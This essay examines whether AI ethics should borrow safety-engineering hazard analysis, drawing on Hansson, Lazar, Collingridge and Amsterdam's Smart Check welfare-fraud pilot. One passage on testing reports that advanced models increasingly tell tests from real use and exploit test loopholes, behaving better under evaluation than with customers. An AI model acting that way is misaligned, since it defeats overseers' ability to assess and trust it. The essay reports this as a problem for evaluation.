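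In the image-generator study, Rismani and colleagues explain that validation is difficult because the analysis predicts failures that have not occurred. They checked their findings against published work, which can confirm that a hazard is known but can't show whether an unfamiliar one is real. If a team removes a hazard before it causes harm, an outsider can't easily tell whether the hazard was real.

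Researchers could still run useful tests. A company could list the hazards of a new product before release, lodge the list with someone independent, and compare it a year later with complaints and incidents. This would show which harms the team missed, and which hazards it left in the design without any resulting complaints or incidents. To test whether hazard analysis improves products, researchers could give several teams the same brief for a small application and ask half to do an FMEA or STPA. The other teams would get the same number of extra hours for testing of their choice, because extra time spent looking for harms might help regardless of the method. Testers who didn't know which teams had done the analysis would then look for faults in all the finished applications.

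A trial like this could detect a toy that tells children where to find matches, but it would be much less likely to detect a benefits system that wrongly refuses a few people a year, or a tool that gradually makes its users distrust their own judgement.

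## Should ethical analysis work like safety engineering?

Even if a trial showed that teams who did an STPA shipped fewer harmful products, ethicists could still object that the engineers' procedure misses or misdescribes much of what they study. Advocates of the engineers' methods, such as Dobbe, Rismani and Winfield, give reasons that fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. Ethical harms come about through states of a system that its makers can control.
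2. People can identify many of these states before anyone uses the system.
3. Preventing a harm is better than repairing it.
4. Hazard analysis can represent ethical harms without distorting them.

The conclusion is that the makers of a system should do its ethical analysis as a hazard analysis, while they are still developing it.

The second premise depends on how well people predict harm, and the third on whether they should act on unproven harms. Someone could accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because the makers might not control the worst harms or a worksheet might misrepresent those harms.

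### Harms beyond the makers' reach

Suppose one company sells a program for screening job applications to 100 employers, and the program marks down people who took several years off to care for a relative. These applicants may be turned away by all 100 employers and shut out of a whole trade. An employer that analysed only its own hiring could still judge the hazard tolerable, on the assumption that anyone it turns away can apply elsewhere.

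In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that harms like this are normal for AI and often emerge from interactions between models, institutions, markets and users, even when no single one of them is at fault. They can also appear late, or far from where anyone is looking. When a regulator restricts one practice, companies may move the work to another organisation, pass the risk on to customers or switch to a similar practice that attracts less attention. Harm then falls in the area the regulator watches but rises elsewhere.

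Paz aims this criticism at regulators who sort AI systems into classes of risk. He proposes mapping the actors involved, how they share decisions, where their incentives conflict and which feedback loops make harm worse. An STPA control diagram already shows much of this, so his criticism applies more to scored lists of failures than to STPA. It still applies to both to some extent, because people adapt to safeguards. If a benefits office forbids stopping payments on a risk score alone, managers may give caseworkers two minutes per case, and the caseworkers will approve whatever the score suggests. An analyst can write down that scenario and add a minimum time per case, but managers will adapt to that rule too, and it isn't clear where the analyst should stop.

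The benefits office also shows that harm can come more from the institution using a tool than from the tool itself. A software company does not run its customers' offices, and may deny responsibility for what happens there. Dobbe thinks companies have often failed to consider such harms in their designs. Drawing on Leveson, he argues that designers are responsible for the environment in which operators make mistakes, and should assume that operators will understand the system differently than they do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* likewise treats harm as the joint product of human, technical and social components. People can therefore reduce it in several places, including datasets, models, organisational processes and professional training.

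Makers can act to prevent harm. The seller of the hiring program can test how it treats carers, refuse to sell it without training, and forbid customers to reject anyone on its score alone. The seller can also see how the program is used across all 100 customers, which no single employer can do.

How much responsibility a maker should take on is harder to say. Hansson uses the example of bridges. People climb the arches, dive into the water, throw things at passing ships, commit crimes in dark corners and jump to their deaths, and bridge designers have not traditionally considered most of this their responsibility. One reason to widen their responsibility is that designers can often solve problems that users cannot, for example by drawing a higher railing. On the other hand, nobody can foresee everything that people will do with a bridge, and it seems unfair to blame a designer for what she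 could not have known.

Makers of general-purpose AI models face an extreme version of this. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly assess the risks of such models because they have too many possible applications. She proposes borrowing an idea from driverless cars, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions under which a system is designed to work. For a car this might be dry motorways in daylight, and for a chatbot it might be homework help for teenagers. Fixing the domain again limits what an analyst has to assess, but the maker still has to keep people from using the system outside it. OpenAI's models, for example, ended up in teddy bears despite its rule against users under 13.

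So the first premise is true of many ethical harms, including some that makers describe as other people's responsibility. For others, only a regulator or legislature can act, and nobody can do that part of the analysis while developing a single product. Governments do not always do it either. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 18 reports that AI committees in US states had published. The committees stressed benefits more than risks and tended to treat each risk in isolation, whereas academic researchers emphasise how risks arise from people and technology together. A committee that considers hiring programs and long-term unemployment in separate chapters could easily miss the applicant who is shut out.

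### What a worksheet can leave out

An STPA begins with a list of losses, and people disagree about what belongs on it. Suppose a care robot tells a woman's daughter whenever the woman skips lunch. The daughter may think the robot is protecting her mother's health, while the mother may think it is informing on her in her own home.

Engineers can answer that they have always had to work with disagreement. *Risk Management* (2009) takes up questions raised at a Royal Academy of Engineering seminar three years earlier, including why risk managers cannot agree on a common value for preventing a death and why moral arguments about rights remain unresolved. But everyone in the dispute over that value agrees that a death counts as a loss, while the mother and daughter disagree about whether being watched is a loss at all.

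An analyst can list the loss that each of them names, which is undetected illness for the daughter and being watched for the mother. This shows early on that their requirements conflict. Sometimes a design can settle the conflict. For example, the robot might ask the mother before it tells anyone. Where no design satisfies both, somebody has to choose between them, and a technical document can hide that anyone made a choice. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, warns that risk regulation often presents policy decisions as technical ones. In her example, regulators who were unsure how to apply animal studies of carcinogens in food to people settled on a factor of one hundred, which looked scientific but came largely from their own judgement. A team that gives "loss of dignity" a severity of 7 is open to the same criticism.

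Risk formulas do little to help ethical analysis. *The Missing Variable* (2025) reviewed the risk expressions in peer-reviewed papers, standards and authoritative reports, and found none that included socio-technical factors alongside probability and consequence. This counts against methods that calculate a score, but not against STPA, which doesn't use a formula.

Another difficulty is that some wrongs cause no noticeable harm. Suppose a bored employee of a company that makes smart locks reads the log of when one tenant comes home, and nothing ever comes of it. Most people would say he wronged her, although she is no worse off in any way she could detect.

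Engineers can deal with harms that no one detects. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines two chemicals, each affecting 1,000 people. The first gives 0.5% of them a cancer almost unknown in anyone else, so doctors can identify each victim. The second raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, which is the same number of extra cases, but these are lost in random variation. Hansson rejects the view that only detectable effects matter. Studies of disease in human populations reliably detect an increase only when it is about a tenth of the existing rate or more. For a disease that one person in ten gets anyway, an extra risk of 1 in 100 could therefore go unseen, while the limits usually proposed for a negligible risk are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. He suggests using safety factors to cover the risks that are too small to detect but too large to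 ignore. A lending program that wrongly refuses five more people in every thousand causes a similar problem, since no one it refused could show that she was one of the five.

The tenant's case is different because there may be no harm to detect. Rismani and colleagues' wide definition of a loss would cover it anyway, so a team could list "someone reads a tenant's movements without permission" as a loss, then work out how this might happen and how to stop it. However, the team would have decided that reading the log is wrong before the hazard analysis began. The later steps do not explain why it is wrong, or whether it would still be wrong if the landlord had asked for it. The fourth premise therefore holds only if people do some of the ethics beforehand, in which case hazard analysis cannot be the whole of ethical analysis.

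Someone also has to decide whether the system should exist. As the example of gender classification showed, FMEA and STPA cannot settle this, and Kaminski finds the same gap in the law. Regulators who think in terms of risk usually assume that people will use a technology, and they try to fix its problems. Of the laws, bills and frameworks on AI that she compared, only three contemplated banning any use, and none set up a true licensing system.

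The engineers' best reply is that inherently safe design can mean not building something at all, as when Winfield and Winkle dropped the child minder from their bear. Kaminski herself points out that American regulators keep medicines and nuclear reactors off the market until someone shows that they are safe enough, so risk regulation can include refusal too. But FMEA, HAZOP and STPA don't require a team to consider whether it should stop, though they allow it to reach that conclusion. Each starts from a description of the system, and the people filling in the worksheet usually work for a company that wants to sell it. A team could correct for this by first asking what people would lose if the product worked perfectly, and by giving someone outside the project the power to act on the answer.

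Outsiders also matter because the people who could be harmed rarely take part in the analysis. Kaminski describes how risk analysts have often judged what is acceptable by its effect on an average person, typically an adult white man, which leaves the risks to everyone who differs from him unassessed. The psychologist Paul Slovic, quoted in *Ethical Intuitions about Risks*, holds that ordinary people's idea of risk is much richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that experts typically leave out. For example, a lay member of the team may understand better than the experts what it is like to be woken by an alarm, even if they know less about how often it fails.

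Menon and colleagues' workshops and the mapping of the Dutch benefits program show that teams can bring such people in. Participants can add a loss to the list, but they have no say in what the company then does about it. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes a method that would at least show who lacks a say. The analyst sorts everyone concerned into three roles that can overlap: people exposed to the risk, people who benefit and people who decide. The analyst then looks for troubling combinations of roles before weighing risks and benefits for each individual. In the Dutch benefits program, applicants are exposed to wrong refusals and benefit from quick decisions but decide nothing, while the politicians who commission the program decide and will probably never apply. Any team doing an STPA could add this step in an hour or two.

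A company can do all of this and change nothing, which Paz calls compliance without control. Documents and audits multiply, and the firms best at producing them may also be best at managing appearances. Ethics principles and review boards have the same problem, so this is a reason to distrust procedures in general. Hazard analysis has one advantage over them, because it ends in requirements specific enough to test. An outsider could find out in an afternoon whether the sepsis tool really hides its estimate when the data are old, but could not test a promise to respect autonomy. The company would have to give the outsider access, though, and testing the requirements would not reveal a hazard that the company left off its list.

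### Engineers already decide who bears a risk

Hazard analysis can also distort ethics by comparing options only by their expected number of deaths. In an example from Hansson, gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory and only one repairman can stop it. If the managers send him in, he has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job. If they release the gas into the air, he is safe, but each of the 10,000 people nearby has a 0.001 chance of being killed. Sending him in leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas leads to 10, so a manager who wants the fewest expected deaths would send him in.

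Hansson says that a rational manager may refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to one man and infringe his rights, though he does not say that sending him is wrong. Many people would probably send the repairman if he volunteered, which supports Hansson's wider point, since the calculation leaves out consent. It also leaves out who gains and who loses. A factory may bring a country more economic benefit than its pollution does damage, while the neighbours bear all of the damage and get only a small share of the benefit. If a team adds up everyone's gains and losses, enough small gains will outweigh any harm to one person.

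Teams that turn hazards into constraints avoid weighing harms against benefits. The rule against stopping payments on a score alone holds however much money the office would save by breaking it, so it works much like a right. But rights against risk cannot be absolute. If your right not to be killed by me included a right against my raising the chance of it at all, I could never drive in your town. Setting a level of risk below which the right lapses does not help much, because, as the philosopher Robert Nozick observed, a tradition that counts the theft of a pin as a violation has no principled place to draw the line. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, accepts that an unqualified right not to have risks imposed on us would require drastic limits on freedom, but also that an ethics based on rights cannot treat imposing risks as generally unobjectionable.

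Hansson presumes that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, then tests rules for when that right can be overridden. Allowing any risk that a greater benefit outweighs would sacrifice a factory's neighbours for the benefit of others. Requiring the benefit to go to the person exposed would stop all car traffic, because I don't benefit from a stranger's journey. Letting people accept the same risk from each other would allow everyone to drive, but it would not cover the common case in which I live beside the factory that makes your goods and you live beside the one that makes mine. Allowing any system of exchanged risks that leaves each person better off would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work for very little pay. He therefore concludes that a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage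 of the person exposed.

Hansson calls this proposal preliminary, and there is much room to disagree about what "equitable" means. Its practical value is that the analyst must show why Ms. Smith, in particular, may be exposed to a risk, whereas the usual approach asks the analyst to show that the risk is worth taking overall.

Hansson sees safety engineering as already a branch of ethics. He writes that risks are "taken, run, or imposed" rather than simply existing. An engineer who decides how strong to make a dam also decides how much risk the people living below it will bear, whether or not she thinks of this as a moral decision. *Safe Design* treats safety as an essential ethical requirement of engineering, and holds that which events a design should be safe against depends partly on what it is morally right to avoid. *The Social Nature of Engineering and Its Implications for Risk Taking*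 argues that the profession's own values imply that engineers ought not to take some sorts of risk at all.

This seems right, and it weakens the idea that ethicists would be borrowing a neutral tool, but it does not show that engineers make these decisions well. In the hypothetical FMEA, ranking needless blood tests above missed infections was a bad moral judgement that nobody on the team had meant to make. Hansson suspects that the lack of qualified ethical analysis is one of the main reasons for mistakes in managing technological risks. If so, engineers and ethicists have equally much to learn from each other.

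### Three systems that do what their makers intended

Hazard analysis covers more than malfunctions, though its critics sometimes assume otherwise. Khlaaf writes that many AI researchers treat a system as safe if it does what its makers or users intend, or follows human values. To a safety engineer, she explains, doing what someone intended only means that the system has met its requirements. Safety is about the harm it may do to others, which can come from the intention itself as well as from a failure to carry it out. She adds that a system needs a risk assessment however good the intention.

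One objection to using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on AI is that engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of its design. Rismani and colleagues did use FMEA to find faults worth knowing about in an image generator, so it may still help prompt discussion. But FMEA lists only failures, so it misses harms from products that work as intended, and ethicists worry about several such products.

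Suppose a city pays benefits to 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are cheating. A program searches every claimant's bank, tax and housing records and catches 900 of the cheats. It also wrongly flags 1% of the honest claimants, or 990 people, so more than half of those it flags are honest. The developers then improve it until it wrongly flags only 99, and a caseworker checks each flag before anything happens. An FMEA team would now have few failures left to score, but the city has still searched the records of 99,000 honest people who gave it no reason to suspect them.

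Adding up gains and losses would probably favour the program. If each honest claimant puts the harm of the intrusion at €20, the total is just under €2 million. If the city recovers €5,000 from each of the 900 cheats, it gains €4.5 million. With larger savings, the same reasoning could also justify searching claimants' phones.

Hansson's question is what an honest claimant gains from being searched. The savings are spread over all taxpayers, while only people on benefits are searched. The sepsis tool also gives false alarms, but a healthy infant who has a needless blood test belongs to the group the tool protects, and nobody could have known before the test that she did not have sepsis. An honest claimant knows from the start that the search will never help her in that way. Two systems with the same rate of false alarms can therefore differ in fairness. The city could narrow the difference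 by searching tax returns just as thoroughly, or by spending what it recovers on higher benefits.

A team using STPA could list "being treated as a suspect without cause" as a loss and write the constraint that officials may not search anyone's records without a specific reason. That constraint rules out the program. Some people would find it too strict, since airports scan every passenger and few passengers feel accused. But airport scanning, unlike the program, protects the people it searches and treats rich and poor alike. The team has to work out whether these differences matter, because completing the worksheet won't settle that.

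Arguing about rights also has gaps. A philosopher might conclude that the search is permissible, perhaps as a fair condition of receiving public money, without learning that the housing records are a year out of date, that caseworkers accept whatever the program suggests, or that complaints never reach the developers. An analyst finds these problems by drawing the control diagram.

In a hypothetical call centre, software reads employees' feelings from their faces and voices, and is nearly always right for everyone. Real products may be far less accurate, but this assumption sets aside objections about error and bias. A HAZOP team could still find many hazards. For example, managers might look at the readings more often than employees expect, or the readings might reach whoever is deciding on redundancies. The team would propose sensible safeguards, such as showing managers only group averages,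 deleting the data every night and banning its use in discipline. These would improve the product, but employees would still have to let a machine read their feelings for eight hours a day to keep their jobs.

Kaminski complains that people improve technologies in this way without asking whether to use them. The engineers can respond by adding another loss to their list, the loss of employees' ability to keep their feelings from their employer. Every state in which the software does its job then becomes hazardous, and the only inherently safe design is not to install it. Hazard analysis can therefore lead a team to refuse the product, but only if someone lists that loss at the start. An equally careful team that left it out would approve the product.

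Sorting people into roles shows that the employer decides and benefits while the employee bears the risk. Her consent counts for little if she would lose her job by refusing. An alarm that watches a lorry driver's eyes and wakes him when he nods off uses similar technology, but the driver's own life is at stake, and a hazard analysis would show that the alarm can work without sending anything to his employer. A general objection to machines that read faces at work would have ruled out both systems.

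Suppose a talking bear never mentions knives or leaks a recording, but it deceives a four-year-old by telling her that it loves her. She believes it and sleeps better, her parents are delighted, and researchers who follow up years later find no ill effects.

Winfield and Winkle's rule against language that suggests feelings would forbid this. If the rule is meant to prevent the effects of deception, such as distress or withdrawal from other people, the bear is acceptable, because this example has no such effects. But if being deceived is itself a loss, the bear is unacceptable even when the child is happy. People who agree on every fact could still disagree about which answer is right. Parents already do voices for stuffed animals and tell their children about Father Christmas, and few people think this wrongs the child. But a company makes money from her attachment and doesn't know her well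 enough to judge when the pretence should end.

Hazard analysis is still worth doing here because the child's pleasure can distract adults from what might go wrong later. The bear depends on a chatbot that another company supplies and can withdraw, as OpenAI did with FoloToy, so it may suddenly stop answering a child who believes it loves her. She may also tell the bear something that an adult urgently needs to know. A team that thought of these scenarios could require the maker to warn parents before ending the service, and could have the bear encourage the child to tell a grown-up about her troubles. These measures would make the bear safer, but its makers would still be telling a small child something they know to be false. They would have to decide whether her happiness makes that acceptable before they could say whether the deception belongs on the list of losses.

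## How far harms can be foreseen

The case for hazard analysis assumes that people can identify many hazards before anyone uses a system. A company designing a talking bear can see from the specification that the bear will tell children it loves them, but not what it will say forty minutes into a conversation or how it will behave after the chatbot's supplier changes the model. The best-known reason to doubt the assumption predates modern chatbots.

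### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology, and that both are rarely true at once. When a technology is new, its makers can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify restricting it. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that little is known early on because a technology's form is still changing, and its effects become evident only as companies turn it into products and people build it into social and economic life.

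Suppose a city buys a program that ranks benefit applications by how suspicious they look. Before the launch, officials could drop any variable in an afternoon, but they don't know which one will cause trouble. Six years later, they have learned which one from complaints. By then the experienced caseworkers have left, the forms use the program's categories, and the city has budgeted around its savings. Officials can still drop the variable, but if the whole program turns out to be a mistake, they no longer have the old system to return to.

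Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma without engaging deeply with Collingridge's work. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he wanted people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could correct later, so that less would depend on forecasts. For the city, that might mean keeping enough caseworkers to run the office without the program.

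The dilemma also has exceptions. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, notes that a new technology's likely consequences are sometimes unknown and sometimes known only to the people developing it. In the second case, waiting for harm to appear would be a mistake, because others could ask the developers. The people who prepared the sepsis tool's data, for example, were in a position to know which variables reflected a doctor's suspicion.

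### Lazar's defence of looking ahead

Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to identify a new technology's ethical problems in advance and shape the technology in response. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, sets out critics' objections to it and then defends it in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Some of the critics' objections are moral. Ethicists who warn about powerful future AI have to agree to some extent with the companies selling it about what it will be able to do, and critics say this makes marketing hype more believable. Critics also say that ethicists neglect people AI is harming now, and that those who focus on the worst outcomes have no advice for the more likely case that AI changes society without destroying it. Ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology two decades ago faced much the same criticism.

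Lazar takes the objections about knowledge more seriously. One is that anticipatory ethics slips into technological determinism, the idea that you can predict what a technology will do to society by looking only at the technology. Early writers on the internet expected people to end up in echo chambers because the technology made this possible, but what happened was much more complicated. Others expected precisely targeted advertising to turn people into puppets, but research has found its effects are modest at best. The other objection is that people are bad at predicting complex social events, and futurists seldom check whether their predictions came true.

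He responds by narrowing the question to a technological horizon, which he defines as the possible worlds we can understand reasonably well from what we know now about AI and society. Within it, ethicists consider plausible extensions of today's systems, hold today's institutions more or less fixed, and look for features of a system that would make particular harms or benefits more likely. For example, large platform companies already have considerable power over their users, and AI agents that carry out long tasks on people's behalf could concentrate that power further. An ethicist can call this a hazard without forecasting that platforms will control every agent.

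Safety engineers do the same when they call an unfenced roof edge a hazard without predicting that anyone will fall. Asking the narrower question mostly answers the charge of determinism, because people's actions can still affect whether a hazard causes harm. It helps less with the problem of bad predictions, because a team with a list of hazards as long as the hiking assistant's can hardly choose among them without some view of which are likely to cause harm.

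Lazar also thinks that conditional projections cannot plausibly add to the hype. That seems too confident, since a newspaper can easily drop the "if". He is more convincing when he argues that critics need empirical evidence to show that warnings about future harms draw attention away from present ones.

He holds that a problem especially calls for anticipation when it has four features:

- the technology is progressing rapidly;
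- the gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be short;
- the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad;
- people have ways of influencing the outcome in advance.

The second is the most disputed for AI. Lazar cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point out that research often takes a long time to become products, which would leave more time to wait and see. He replies that nearly every part of society already runs on software from the companies that build or finance the most advanced AI, so a new model can reach billions of people in an ordinary update. On the fourth, he contrasts AI with cloning and medicine, where ethicists can advise on whether to proceed but can rarely adjust the technology itself.

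These features are reasons to try to foresee harms, but they don't make success more likely. Rapid progress and a wide range of outcomes make foresight harder. The fourth feature is that people can still change things at this early stage, which is one part of Collingridge's dilemma. The technological horizon is meant to deal with the other part, the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects early on.

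It is less clear that the horizon reaches as far as Lazar wants. He suspects that it includes transformative AI, meaning AI that rapidly changes almost every part of society and has capabilities "whose contours (and effects) are hard to anticipate in detail". Such AI is hard to fit within a horizon made up of worlds we can understand reasonably well. He argues that it will probably resemble today's systems, come from today's leading companies and arrive in a society much like ours. Even if he is wrong, his suggestion to examine the future that a company says it is building is still useful. If a company aims to build superintelligence and has not considered how the public would keep democratic control of it, an ethicist can object today without predicting anything.

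### Did warnings about biased algorithms work?

Lazar treats the response to discriminatory machine learning as an instructive success. He argues that because researchers exposed the bias early, proposed remedies and argued against using systems that could not be repaired, the harm has so far been less severe than a reader of the research might have feared. His examples of bias are a Google photo classifier that produced racist results, early search results for the phrase "black girls", and facial recognition that worked better for some groups than for others.

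In all three cases, people found the problem in products already in use. Lazar allows for this by saying that the researchers intervened "ex ante (or at least early)", but intervening early is quick correction, which even someone who doubted foresight altogether could support. He also doesn't measure the effect of the warnings. To show that they reduced the harm, he would need an estimate of how much harm would have occurred without them and a reliable count of how much did occur.

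The count is doubtful because discrimination can go on for years before anyone measures it. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple rule-based algorithm to help choose which students to check for improper claims. It gave risk scores to more than 350,000 students and contributed to indirect discrimination, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). The audit used a tool that looks for groups a system treats unusually, without needing to know anyone's ethnicity. Students in the cluster with the most bias were more often in vocational education and lived close to their parents. Lazar could fairly reply that his claim concerns machine learning, while this algorithm used hand-written rules. But the agency kept using it for five years after the best-known research on biased facial recognition appeared in 2018.

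Some agencies never looked for bias in their welfare algorithms, though warnings about such bias had been in print for years. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has investigated welfare algorithms in five European countries, asked Rotterdam about its system for predicting welfare fraud. The city replied that it had never run code to test whether the system flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

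The best evidence on the other side comes from Amsterdam, where officials tested their welfare system for bias before using it on anyone, with methods from academic research on fairness. But they did so largely because of harm that had already occurred, above all the childcare benefits scandal. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) quotes Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser: "We've learned from the things that happened before us." So early warnings probably did reduce harm where an organisation was already worried enough to act on them. Nobody has shown how much, or that this explains why total harm is lower than people feared.

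### Why AI is harder to foresee than a pump

An engineer choosing a pump for a waterworks knows what it is for and roughly how hard it will run, and the metal will wear in use as it did in the laboratory. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, calls such systems complicated. An aircraft engine, for example, has many interacting parts, but someone with enough information can predict what it will do. Paz contrasts these with complex adaptive systems, in which people and organisations respond to the system and to attempts to control it, and includes AI in society among the latter. The contrast is a little too neat, since aircraft have pilots and airlines too, but AI does differ from a pump in ways that matter to an analyst.

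Unlike a pump, which only moves liquid, a chatbot can be asked to draft a complaint, explain a diagnosis or play the part of a bear. Khlaaf therefore wants makers to specify a system's use in advance. Developers also don't write down how a trained model should behave in each case, so they find out what it has learned by testing it. For example, nobody at FoloToy wrote a rule that its toy bear should raise sexual topics that the user hadn't mentioned.

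AI systems also change after the hazard analysis. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may get a new version without asking for it, and a hazard list accurate in March may describe a model no customer is using by June. Even a repair can break something that used to work.

Engineers learn about a new design largely by testing it. They can load a bridge with lorries and measure how far it bends, and measuring does not change how the bridge behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, this kind of testing is becoming less reliable for advanced AI, because it is now more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A model may therefore behave better in tests than it does with customers, and a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

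Test questions are often tidier than real requests, and the answers have no real consequences, so a model has plenty of clues that it is being tested. More realistic tests would help, but the most realistic material is what real people have typed, often in confidence, and reusing it puts their privacy at risk.

Test results can mislead even when a model is far too simple to recognise that it is being tested. Amsterdam's welfare program, a modest statistical model, did well on old applications but badly on new ones.

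### Smart Check: building a fair fraud detector

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced. The applicant may also wait longer for the money. More than half of the investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a program to take over the first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while catching a larger share of the applications with real errors. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city projected in one document that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

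The city took more care than most. Its developers chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect, and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights, training to stop staff trusting the program too much, and a rule that different employees check a flag, investigate the application and make the final decision. The city also consulted its data protection officer, academics and the consulting firm Deloitte.

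The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, met city staff three times. Its criticism led the developers to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 it still asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

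The developers also had to decide how to measure fairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first version of the model, and which group it treated worse depended on the measure.

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all applicants does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| What share of all applicants does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
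| Of those who should not be investigated, what share does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Of those it flags, what share did it flag wrongly? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure so that the burden of wrongful investigation would fall equally on both groups.

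It could not have satisfied all four. Suppose the developers adjust the model until it wrongly flags 15 in every 100 people in both groups, but it flags 50 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants and 35 in every 100 Dutch ones. Then 30% of the flags against non-Dutch applicants would be wrong (15 out of 50), compared with 43% of those against Dutch applicants (15 out of 35). As long as the true rate of problem applications differs between groups, closing one gap tends to open another. Listing "unfair treatment" as a loss in a hazard analysis would not have shown the team which gap to close.

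### Smart Check: the bias before and during the pilot

The city first ran the model on about a year of past applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against people with a migration background, while the caseworkers it was meant to replace were biased in the opposite direction. The city could make this comparison because it had also measured the caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do.

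The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants whose files had deserved investigation, they gave non-Western nationals less weight and Western nationals more. They did the reverse among applicants who had done nothing wrong. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the public register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

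In 2023 it tried Smart Check on real applicants for about three months, with these results.

| Stage | Whom the screening wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; Dutch nationals |
| First model, past applications | Men (14% more likely than women); people without Dutch nationality (30% more likely); people with non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Western and non-Western applicants almost level; the gap between men and women remained |
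| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (22% more likely than men); Dutch nationals |

The reporters also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not checked in its own bias analysis. Lighthouse Reports traced part of this to the reweighting of the data, which the developers had done as a repair, because the gap between full-time parents and others widened afterward.

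Smart Check also failed at its main purpose. It sent more people to investigators than before and was barely better at picking out the applications that warranted investigation.

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed such bias. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

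After stopping Smart Check, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told reporters for the Pulitzer Center article that this was "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that the council had always said so. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to deal with people in person.

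### What the desk missed and the pilot caught

Some people did foresee the risk of bias. Van der Vliet says the possibility of a discriminatory computer system was one reason her group opposed the pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall while leaving the model unfair to, say, migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect. But no one seems to have predicted that the model would become biased against Dutch nationals and women, which only the pilot showed.

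Analysts could have foreseen the extra investigations. The developers trained the model on past investigations, in which more than half of the files were marked as deserving investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of cases. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have corrected this by raising the score at which the model flags someone. An analyst who examined the sepsis tool's data in the same way might have asked whether the infants in it resembled those on the ward.

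The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and part of it may be chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 120 men (15%) and 146 women (18.3%), a rate 22% higher for women. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur in about one pilot in twelve. The figures from before the pilot are also somewhat uncertain, because the city struggled to reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran them for the journalists.

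According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. That comparison would have shown whether the applicants had changed or the model was at fault. In the Pulitzer Center version of the article, however, a human reviewed each application alongside the model.

Despite the Smart Check case, desk analysis may still reveal some kinds of discrimination. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how Rotterdam's algorithm ranked welfare recipients by, among other things, their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that people could have identified the algorithm's biases before the city used it, by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare. This is plausible, because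 a reader can see without a pilot that treating fluency in Dutch as a risk factor for fraud could discriminate.

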